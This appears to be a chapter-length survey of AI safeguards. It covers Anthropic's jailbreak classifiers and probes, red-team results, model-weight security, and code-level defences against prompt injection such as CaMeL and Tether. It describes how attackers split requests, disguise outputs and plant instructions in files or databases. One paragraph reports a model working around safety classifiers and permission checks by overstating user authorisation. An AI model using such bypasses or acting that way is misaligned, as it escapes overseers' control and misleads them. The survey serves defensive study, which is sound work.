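The design starts from a list of plain-English rules for what the classifiers should block and what they should let through. Anthropic calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. The rules on chemical weapons permit topics such as school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and restrict topics such as buying or purifying controlled substances. Sharma and colleagues found that listing permitted topics was essential for limiting refusals of innocent questions.

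Anthropic then generates the training examples from the rules:

1. A version of Claude without safety training writes requests on every listed topic, along with harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model throws out any accidental refusals.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
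4. Engineers fine-tune smaller or equal-sized copies of Claude on the result, mixed with ordinary harmless conversations, until they can tell the two kinds apart.

To cover a new danger, staff edit the rules and repeat the procedure, leaving the weights of the model that answers users alone.

The first version used two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, and the other estimated, at each token as Claude generated its reply, the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. Once the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the reply off. Safety training mostly affects a reply's opening words, but this check continues to the last word, so forcing a compliant opening is not enough to defeat it.

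### Attacks on the first version

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten questions with a single method. When graders required the full detail of an unprotected model's answer, the best participant got six answers, counting every method they tried.

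Many of the better results came from exploiting the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others elicited very long answers that scored points because of their length.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the contest's prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training, a low rate because so many testers had watered down their questions. Safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

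The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product, so the team built a cheaper system with a longer list of permitted topics. The new system cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But the human testers had attacked only the prototype, so the best evidence of robustness doesn't come from the system with the tolerable refusal rate.

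Partial protection may still help a lot when a project has many steps. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure Sharma and colleagues took from their most successful tester. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten independent steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent, though, because a method that works on one often works on the next.

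Anthropic later wrote that a bounty programme for the first version had found one universal jailbreak. The 2025 paper counts none, though it describes one apparent success caused by a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. The difference is probably because Anthropic also ran a public contest in February 2025.

### Reading both sides of the conversation

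Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Some attackers got past the input classifier by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking fragments for Claude to reassemble. Others had Claude disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which never received the question, did not flag it.

These attacks also made Claude perform worse. On a test of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces performance less.

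An exchange classifier replaced the two classifiers. It judges each part of the reply together with the prompt. This made it harder to break, but it took 50% more compute because a larger model now had to check the replies.

A two-stage system used a small classifier to screen all traffic and send about 10% of it to a stronger one. The small classifier could raise many false alarms because an alarm triggered a second check rather than a refusal. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, though much of the saving came from a newer model and better engineering at the second stage.

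### Probes

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the guarded model's own activations. At each token it computes

z = w · ψ + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where ψ is the list of activations from all of Claude's layers, w is a list of numbers learned in training, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Suppose there were only two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = −3. Activations of (3, 1) would give z = 2 and p = 88%, while (1, 1) would give z = −2 and p = 12%. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, like the one that Arditi and colleagues erased to stop models refusing. Here the provider uses a direction to detect harmful requests.

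The probe adds little computation because it uses activations that Claude already computes. In the paper's example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion weights takes about eight billion operations per token.

Training a probe raises a difficulty, because each training label applies to a whole exchange while the probe has to judge at every token. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to distrust the harmless beginning. Cunningham and colleagues average the score z over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word cannot set off an alarm, and then weight the loss at each position t by

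eᶻᵗ / Σ eᶻ,

where zₜ is the averaged score at that position and the sum runs over all positions. If three positions score −4, −4 and 3, the last gets 99.8% of the weight, and the probe pays almost nothing for calling the opening harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the penalty on the worst false alarm, the one that would have cut off an innocent user.

When the probe's score is high enough, the system passes the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Together they do better than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

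Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, since a prompt can shape Claude's words more easily than its internal state. That is plausible when attackers cannot see the activations. But the direct comparison of probes with other classifiers used a fixed set of about 7,000 recorded attacks, and Nasr and colleagues have shown with adaptive attacks that a fixed set can make a defence look stronger than it is. The tests in which people attacked the complete system are better evidence.

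### How much the second version improved

In the table, a serious breach is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious breaches in testing | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
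| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in cost. The final system costs about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude.

Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. The first figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations with the 2025 system, and the second from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic with the final system, which had different rules. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the first design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

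The gain in robustness is the hardest to judge. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious breach, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. That is the lowest rate in the table. But if the final system were as breakable as the two-stage one, testers would have had a 48% chance of finding one breach or none in the same number of queries. Anthropic had also raised the top reward and replaced half the questions before it tested the last two systems, which makes them harder to compare with the earlier ones.

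In the bounty programme, nobody found a jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer every question as fully as an unprotected model. A footnote reports that experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools. The paper gives no results from such experts for the final system. Bounty results show what participants can do for the money on offer, which may be much less than the best attackers can do.

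### The classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic built its 2026 releases around this design. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as one set of weights under two names. Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 is for vetted partners and runs with the relevant ones lifted. When a classifier fires in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, takes over the request.

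Anthropic put a rough attack budget on the cybersecurity safeguards. It expected them to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but not to be perfect. The tests before release gave mixed support:

- Anthropic's automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training, could retreat and try again whenever a classifier blocked it. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7.
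- In a public contest on Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards, about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks, each for one simple task. Contestants could not automate their attacks on a large scale or rewind a conversation after a block.
- A security firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about five days applying AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking and found no universal jailbreak. It did get some answers to single questions.
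- AISI's own testers had a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days they could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task out of the model, but not reliably a whole one.

AISI was still working on its attack when Fable 5 went on sale. After a different jailbreak led the US government to restrict the model, Anthropic added another classifier to block it. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that doesn't cover other techniques.

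The classifiers also block some harmless requests from honest users, because Anthropic sets the threshold so that a request has to look clearly safe to pass. Anthropic calls these blocked harmless requests the "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. This is a nuisance for people who defend computer systems, because much of their work resembles an attack.

In the same announcement, Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily somebody could find it. The scale resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's work factor, but also counts the attacker's gain. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak, the top band, which doesn't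 rule out less severe ones. Fable 5.1 blocks far less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but still more than Claude Opus 5, another recent model.

### Anderson's three requirements

The classifiers are closer to tamperproof than trained refusals are. Users cannot access their weights or thresholds, and defeating Claude's own refusals does not switch the classifiers off. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic made this argument in June when it disputed a researcher's claim to have broken Fable 5. Anthropic added that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information.

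The probe is less independent than the separate classifier because its parameters are fitted to one model's activations. Anthropic had to train a new probe for Opus 4.8 before running the public contest on that model. Any change to the guarded model's weights, including fine-tuning by a customer, can therefore disrupt the probe. If fine-tuning shifted the activations enough to keep the probe's score low, the stronger classifier would never receive the exchange. The published tests do not cover this case, and a provider that sells fine-tuning would have to check the probe again on every customer's version.

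The model itself can also get around a check. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish the user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, but an agent with command-line access has more ways around a check than a person at a chat window.

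In principle, the design does well on Anderson's requirement that the check always run, because every exchange goes through the probe. But only about 5.5% of exchanges reach the stronger classifier, so the probe alone decides the rest. The classifiers cover only the subjects in their rules, and Anthropic exempts approved customers, which makes the approval process part of the security mechanism. The classifiers also judge one conversation at a time, so an attacker can split a project into harmless pieces across many conversations or several accounts. Davies and colleagues found the same weakness in checks on fine-tuning data. Anthropic also uses slower monitoring after the fact.

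The design fails on verification. Anybody can read the rules, which is an improvement on refusals trained into weights, but the rules are only the policy. The mechanism is a fine-tuned language model, and nobody can prove that it follows them. The probe looks more promising because it is so small, but the one in the paper's example still has about 188,000 numbers, not far short of the 200,000 to 300,000 instructions that made GCOS III too large for Anderson to analyse. Its input is also computed with the billions of weights in the guarded model, so a proof about the probe alone would establish very little. Testing is the remaining option, and the experts who broke the two-stage system illustrate Anderson's complaint about tiger teams.

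### Keeping the weights

All of this protection runs on Anthropic's computers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so someone who stole Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5 without any classifier. The only safeguard left would be the trained refusals, which attackers have removed from other models for a few dollars.

The usual scale for protection against theft comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attacker that each should stop:

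| Level | Attacker it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, when the theft is a top priority |

RAND thought that the highest level would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

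Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework refers to RAND's levels directly and recommends higher ones as a model's abilities become more dangerous. Anthropic uses its own standard, ASL-3, which it introduced in May 2025. Its controls include two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The speed limits work because weight files are so large. In a hypothetical case where a model fills two terabytes and the limit lets out 50 gigabytes a day unnoticed, a thief would need 40 days, and security staff could interrupt the theft on any of them.

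California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or alteration, but it does not specify how secure the weights must be.

In the June system card, Anthropic acknowledged that a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritizing these attempts, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. That comparison offers only limited reassurance, because Anthropic also considers Mythos 5 able to give significant help to well-resourced groups working on biological weapons. It kept the ASL-3 controls in place and said that protection against such state attackers was still under development.

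## CaMeL: enforcing rules on an AI agent with ordinary code

Anthropic's classifiers check the text that Claude writes. When a model works as an agent, much of the possible harm comes from its actions, such as forwarding a private file or paying a stranger, and ordinary code can check an action before it happens. Here the code restricts the model itself, treating it as an untrusted program.

CaMeL limits what instructions hidden by an attacker in an email or a file can achieve if a model follows them. It does not try to make the model better at spotting them. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind.

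### Sending Bob a document

CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by the software developer Simon Willison for an assistant with two models. A planner takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees the contents of emails, files or web pages. A reader processes those contents but has no tools, so hostile text can mislead it but cannot make it act.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in this proposal. Their example is a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. In CaMeL, the planner turns this request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. Simplified, it might look like this:

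```
notes = find_file("notes of last meeting")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, a program that carries out another program's instructions, then runs the five lines.

Suppose Eve can edit the notes and has added a sentence telling any AI system that Bob's address is eve@example.com. Her sentence cannot add a sixth line to the plan, because the planner wrote all five lines before anything opened the file. But separating the two models does not stop the reader from returning Eve's address as Bob's. If it does, the last line will send her the document.

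CaMeL's remedy is to tag every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of the system, describes two kinds of tag. Sources record where a value came from, and readers record who may see it. A value computed from other values takes on their tags. The address comes from notes that other people can edit, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted. The document keeps a list of the people who may read it.

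Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the tool's name, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy for email might require that the recipient's address come from a trusted source, or that the recipient already have permission to read the attachment. Eve's address meets neither condition, so the interpreter stops the email or asks the user.

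Bob's real address would have carried the same tag, since it came from the same notes. If Bob is a known contact, or can already open the document, the email goes out. Otherwise the interpreter treats his address as it treats Eve's, because it can establish where an address came from but not whether it is the right one.

CaMeL's policies work like the Multics check on addresses from callers: a value from Eve's text cannot borrow the user's authority.

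### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Nasr and colleagues broke eight defences, contains 97 user tasks set in a simulated bank, travel service, office and Slack workspace. It has 629 test cases in which an attacker's instructions sit in something the agent reads. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a document, which CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the agent only quoted a hotel review that contained the text the benchmark was looking for.

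Later tests by other researchers confirm that very few attacks get through, but they also show a large loss of usefulness. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, ran the whole benchmark with three agent models:

| Agent model | Tasks completed, no protection → CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no protection → CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% → 38.0% | 47.0% → 0.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 87.0% → 40.4% | 28.3% → 0.4% |
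| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.8% → 26.5% | 32.3% → 0.0% |

The task figures are for runs without an attack. No user was present to approve blocked actions, so a task failed whenever CaMeL would have stopped to ask. A user willing to answer these requests would complete more tasks than the table shows.

Garby and colleagues traced the drop in completed tasks to the policies by rerunning the banking tasks with and without them. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 without policies and 18 with them. The policies therefore reduced the number of completed runs by nearly half. Without policies, separating the planner from the reader stopped all but 5 of 622 attacks. With policies, CaMeL stopped all 588.

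The policies matter more than these results suggest, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts and most of the banking attacks need an action that the user's task never calls for. An attacker who knew the design would try to change a value, as Eve did, and only the policy helps against that. The separation can also fail, as it did in two of the five successful attacks. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool. The text in the file could not add a step, but the program already contained every step an attacker might want.

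### Mistakes in the interpreter

CaMeL's policies and interpreter are ordinary code outside the model. Hostile text cannot rewrite them, and every tool call in the plan passes through them. CaMeL therefore does far better than a trained refusal on Anderson's first two requirements, that a protection mechanism be tamperproof and always invoked. Debenedetti and colleagues left a formal treatment of the third, verification, to later work.

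Garby and colleagues found several mistakes in the interpreter. It treated an untrusted value as trusted once the value was placed inside a longer piece of text. It also marked a variable as secret only when a secret caused the program to change it. If a program changed a variable only when a bank balance was low, an unchanged variable would reveal that the balance was high but carry no mark. The loop that tries again after a failure, which is outside the interpreter, could also leak secrets. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and enough attempts can reveal all of it.

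The planner writes its program without seeing hostile text, so an attacker may find it hard to make it write a program that leaks data. The mistakes also have definite locations, and engineers can repair them once they find them, as they could in Multics.

Garby and colleagues avoided this kind of mistake by designing a small programming language, LLMbda, and proving properties of its interpreter in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proofs cover every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while it works. Their agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2, and attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attempts across three models. But unlike CaMeL, their system lets the planner declare in its program that it accepts a particular untrusted value. Both successful attacks used this exception. The user had told the agent to pay according to a file, and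 the attacker had changed the file.

### Tether: running the command before allowing it

CaMeL depends on knowing what each tool does, which is hard when an agent writes software by typing commands into a terminal, because one command can start a script that reads files and contacts other computers. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It records what the command does, translates the record into actions of 11 kinds, such as read, copy and upload, and checks these against a policy. It then either makes the changes permanent or discards them.

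Suppose an agent may upload a status report to an outside website but must keep the company's inventory private. Tether allows it to upload the report. If the agent then overwrites the report with the inventory, Tether marks the report as sensitive and blocks the agent from running the same upload command again. A list of permitted commands could not distinguish the two uploads because the commands are identical.

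Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean and proved general facts about it, for example that adding a permissive rule can never override a required one. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they tested, which hold for sequences of actions of any length. Two of these are that data marked secret never leaves the local machine, and that it never enters the agent's working memory if none was there at the start.

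These proofs cover the 11 kinds of action, and they apply to a real computer only if the translation misses nothing. They also assume that the operating system, the recording software, the network filter and Lean work correctly, and that the agent cannot alter the monitor or its rules. The translation has no proof, so the team tested it with randomly generated file operations and with an AI agent told to get around it. In ten tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the team closed the gaps it found. Anderson thought a final round of tests with no successful attacks was weak evidence, but here only the translation depends on such evidence, because the rules have proofs.

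In recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 honest runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the honest runs. With Tether's policy written into its instructions, Auto Mode caught 89.2% and stopped 3.5%. The comparison covers only runs in which Tether could follow every action, so it leaves out background programs and databases. The team refined the policy on runs from these benchmarks, so false alarms may be more common in unfamiliar work.

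### Proof-Carrying Contracts: a proof with every action

Whoever writes a policy has to foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, move much of this work to the agent. The parties agree only on conditions that must always hold. With each tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the call preserves them. A program called the Airlock works out the exact statement to prove, checks the proof, and performs the call only if the proof is correct. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, while the Airlock can check it easily.

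In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The contract limits spending to €2,000 including fees, allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate, and requires hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10. If the agent has committed s euros and wants to make a booking for m, it must prove that

s + m ≤ 2,000.

After a booking of €900, it can prove this only for m up to €1,100. Later, a hostile email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. To obey, the agent would have to prove that the address belongs to the consulate. That statement is false, so no proof exists and the passport is not sent, and the Airlock does not have to detect that the email was an attack.

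Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold at every moment, for every agent and every sequence of requests, even if the agent is working against the family. They also prove that the contract ends as agreed, with the agency's fee released only on proof that the job is complete. They have formalised the theory in Lean. They assume nothing about the agent, so the guarantee does not need to be proved again when the agency changes its model. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and its isolation of the agent, and the descriptions of each tool's effects. If the description of the booking tool left out a cancellation charge, the agent could meet every proof requirement and still overspend.

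Some contract terms, such as whether a hotel suits a family, are hard to write as a formula. For these, the parties appoint an "expert", which may be an AI model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as true. If the model rates a hotel 7, the proof establishes only that it gave that rating, which is probably a weaker assurance than the family wants.

### Somebody has to write the rules

Proving that a policy meets its stated goals does not help if the goals are wrong or missing. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's users have to write and maintain policies, and that people asked to approve too many actions may start approving everything. Willison, who thinks highly of the system, is nervous about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Sistla and colleagues point out that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux,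 took about five years to develop.

Hempel and colleagues measured how much strict rules reduce an agent's usefulness, using their own system, KAIROS, which checks an agent's actions from outside. When KAIROS refused every action its policy could not confirm as safe, GPT-4.1 completed 42.7% of the AgentDojo tasks, close to the figure for CaMeL. When a separate language model decided the doubtful cases, the agent completed 85.1%, recovering most of the lost usefulness, and only 2.7% of attacks succeeded, about as many as under the strict setting. But the judging model reads untrusted text that can mislead it, which brings back some of the uncertainty the rules had removed. In a test with a weaker agent model and an attacker that rewrote its texts over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

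Rules are also harder to apply when nobody can list the steps of a task in advance. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on open-ended tasks that require them to plan as they discover new information. Several defences that kept GPT-4o useful on AgentDojo made it much less useful on AgentDyn. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own test on these tasks because its program is fixed before the work begins.

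### Routes around the check

An outside check protects only against actions that pass through it, and the Gemini CLI agent avoided one such check by using the command line. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious way around such checks in systems where several agents work together.

In one test, three connected agents each had their own copy of CaMeL and no additional policies. One could query a database of job applicants, another could send messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but someone had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents to handle the text treated it as untrusted data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treats any request it receives as trusted.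 Although every copy of CaMeL worked as designed, the messaging agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to that address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this flaw by sending instructions and data between agents separately, with the tags attached. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate copies of CaMeL and 0.0% with the fix. The flaw rarely matters against the benchmark's standard attacks, but an attacker who knows about it can exploit it.

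*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) gives a single trusted program the only access to outside services. Each approval applies to one exact request, so changing the recipient afterwards makes it invalid. The protection works only if the agent has no other way to reach those services, and whoever installs the system has to make sure of that. Like a filter on an open-weight model, it also depends on the person running the agent choosing to keep it.

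### Harm in the text itself

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so it offers no protection against a user who asks for dangerous information. Its tags are no better than lists of permissions at separating dangerous text from harmless text, because a dangerous paragraph and a harmless one from the same chemistry textbook have the same source and permitted readers. A policy could forbid an assistant to open the textbook, but that would also stop the assistant from using it to help students, and a model that learned the chemistry in training could answer without the book.

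Hempel and colleagues exclude harm done by an agent's reply alone from their threat model. Some actions present the same difficulty because checking them requires judging content. Sistla and colleagues found that this was true of 28.2% of the recorded runs that Tether could not fully follow on one benchmark, and 22.1% on the other. For example, an agent allowed to edit a file can put malicious code in it without breaking any rule about files or networks. Garby and colleagues found a similar limit with the altered payment file. Code can establish that the payment instructions came from a file the user told the agent to obey, but recognising them as fraudulent requires understanding what they mean.
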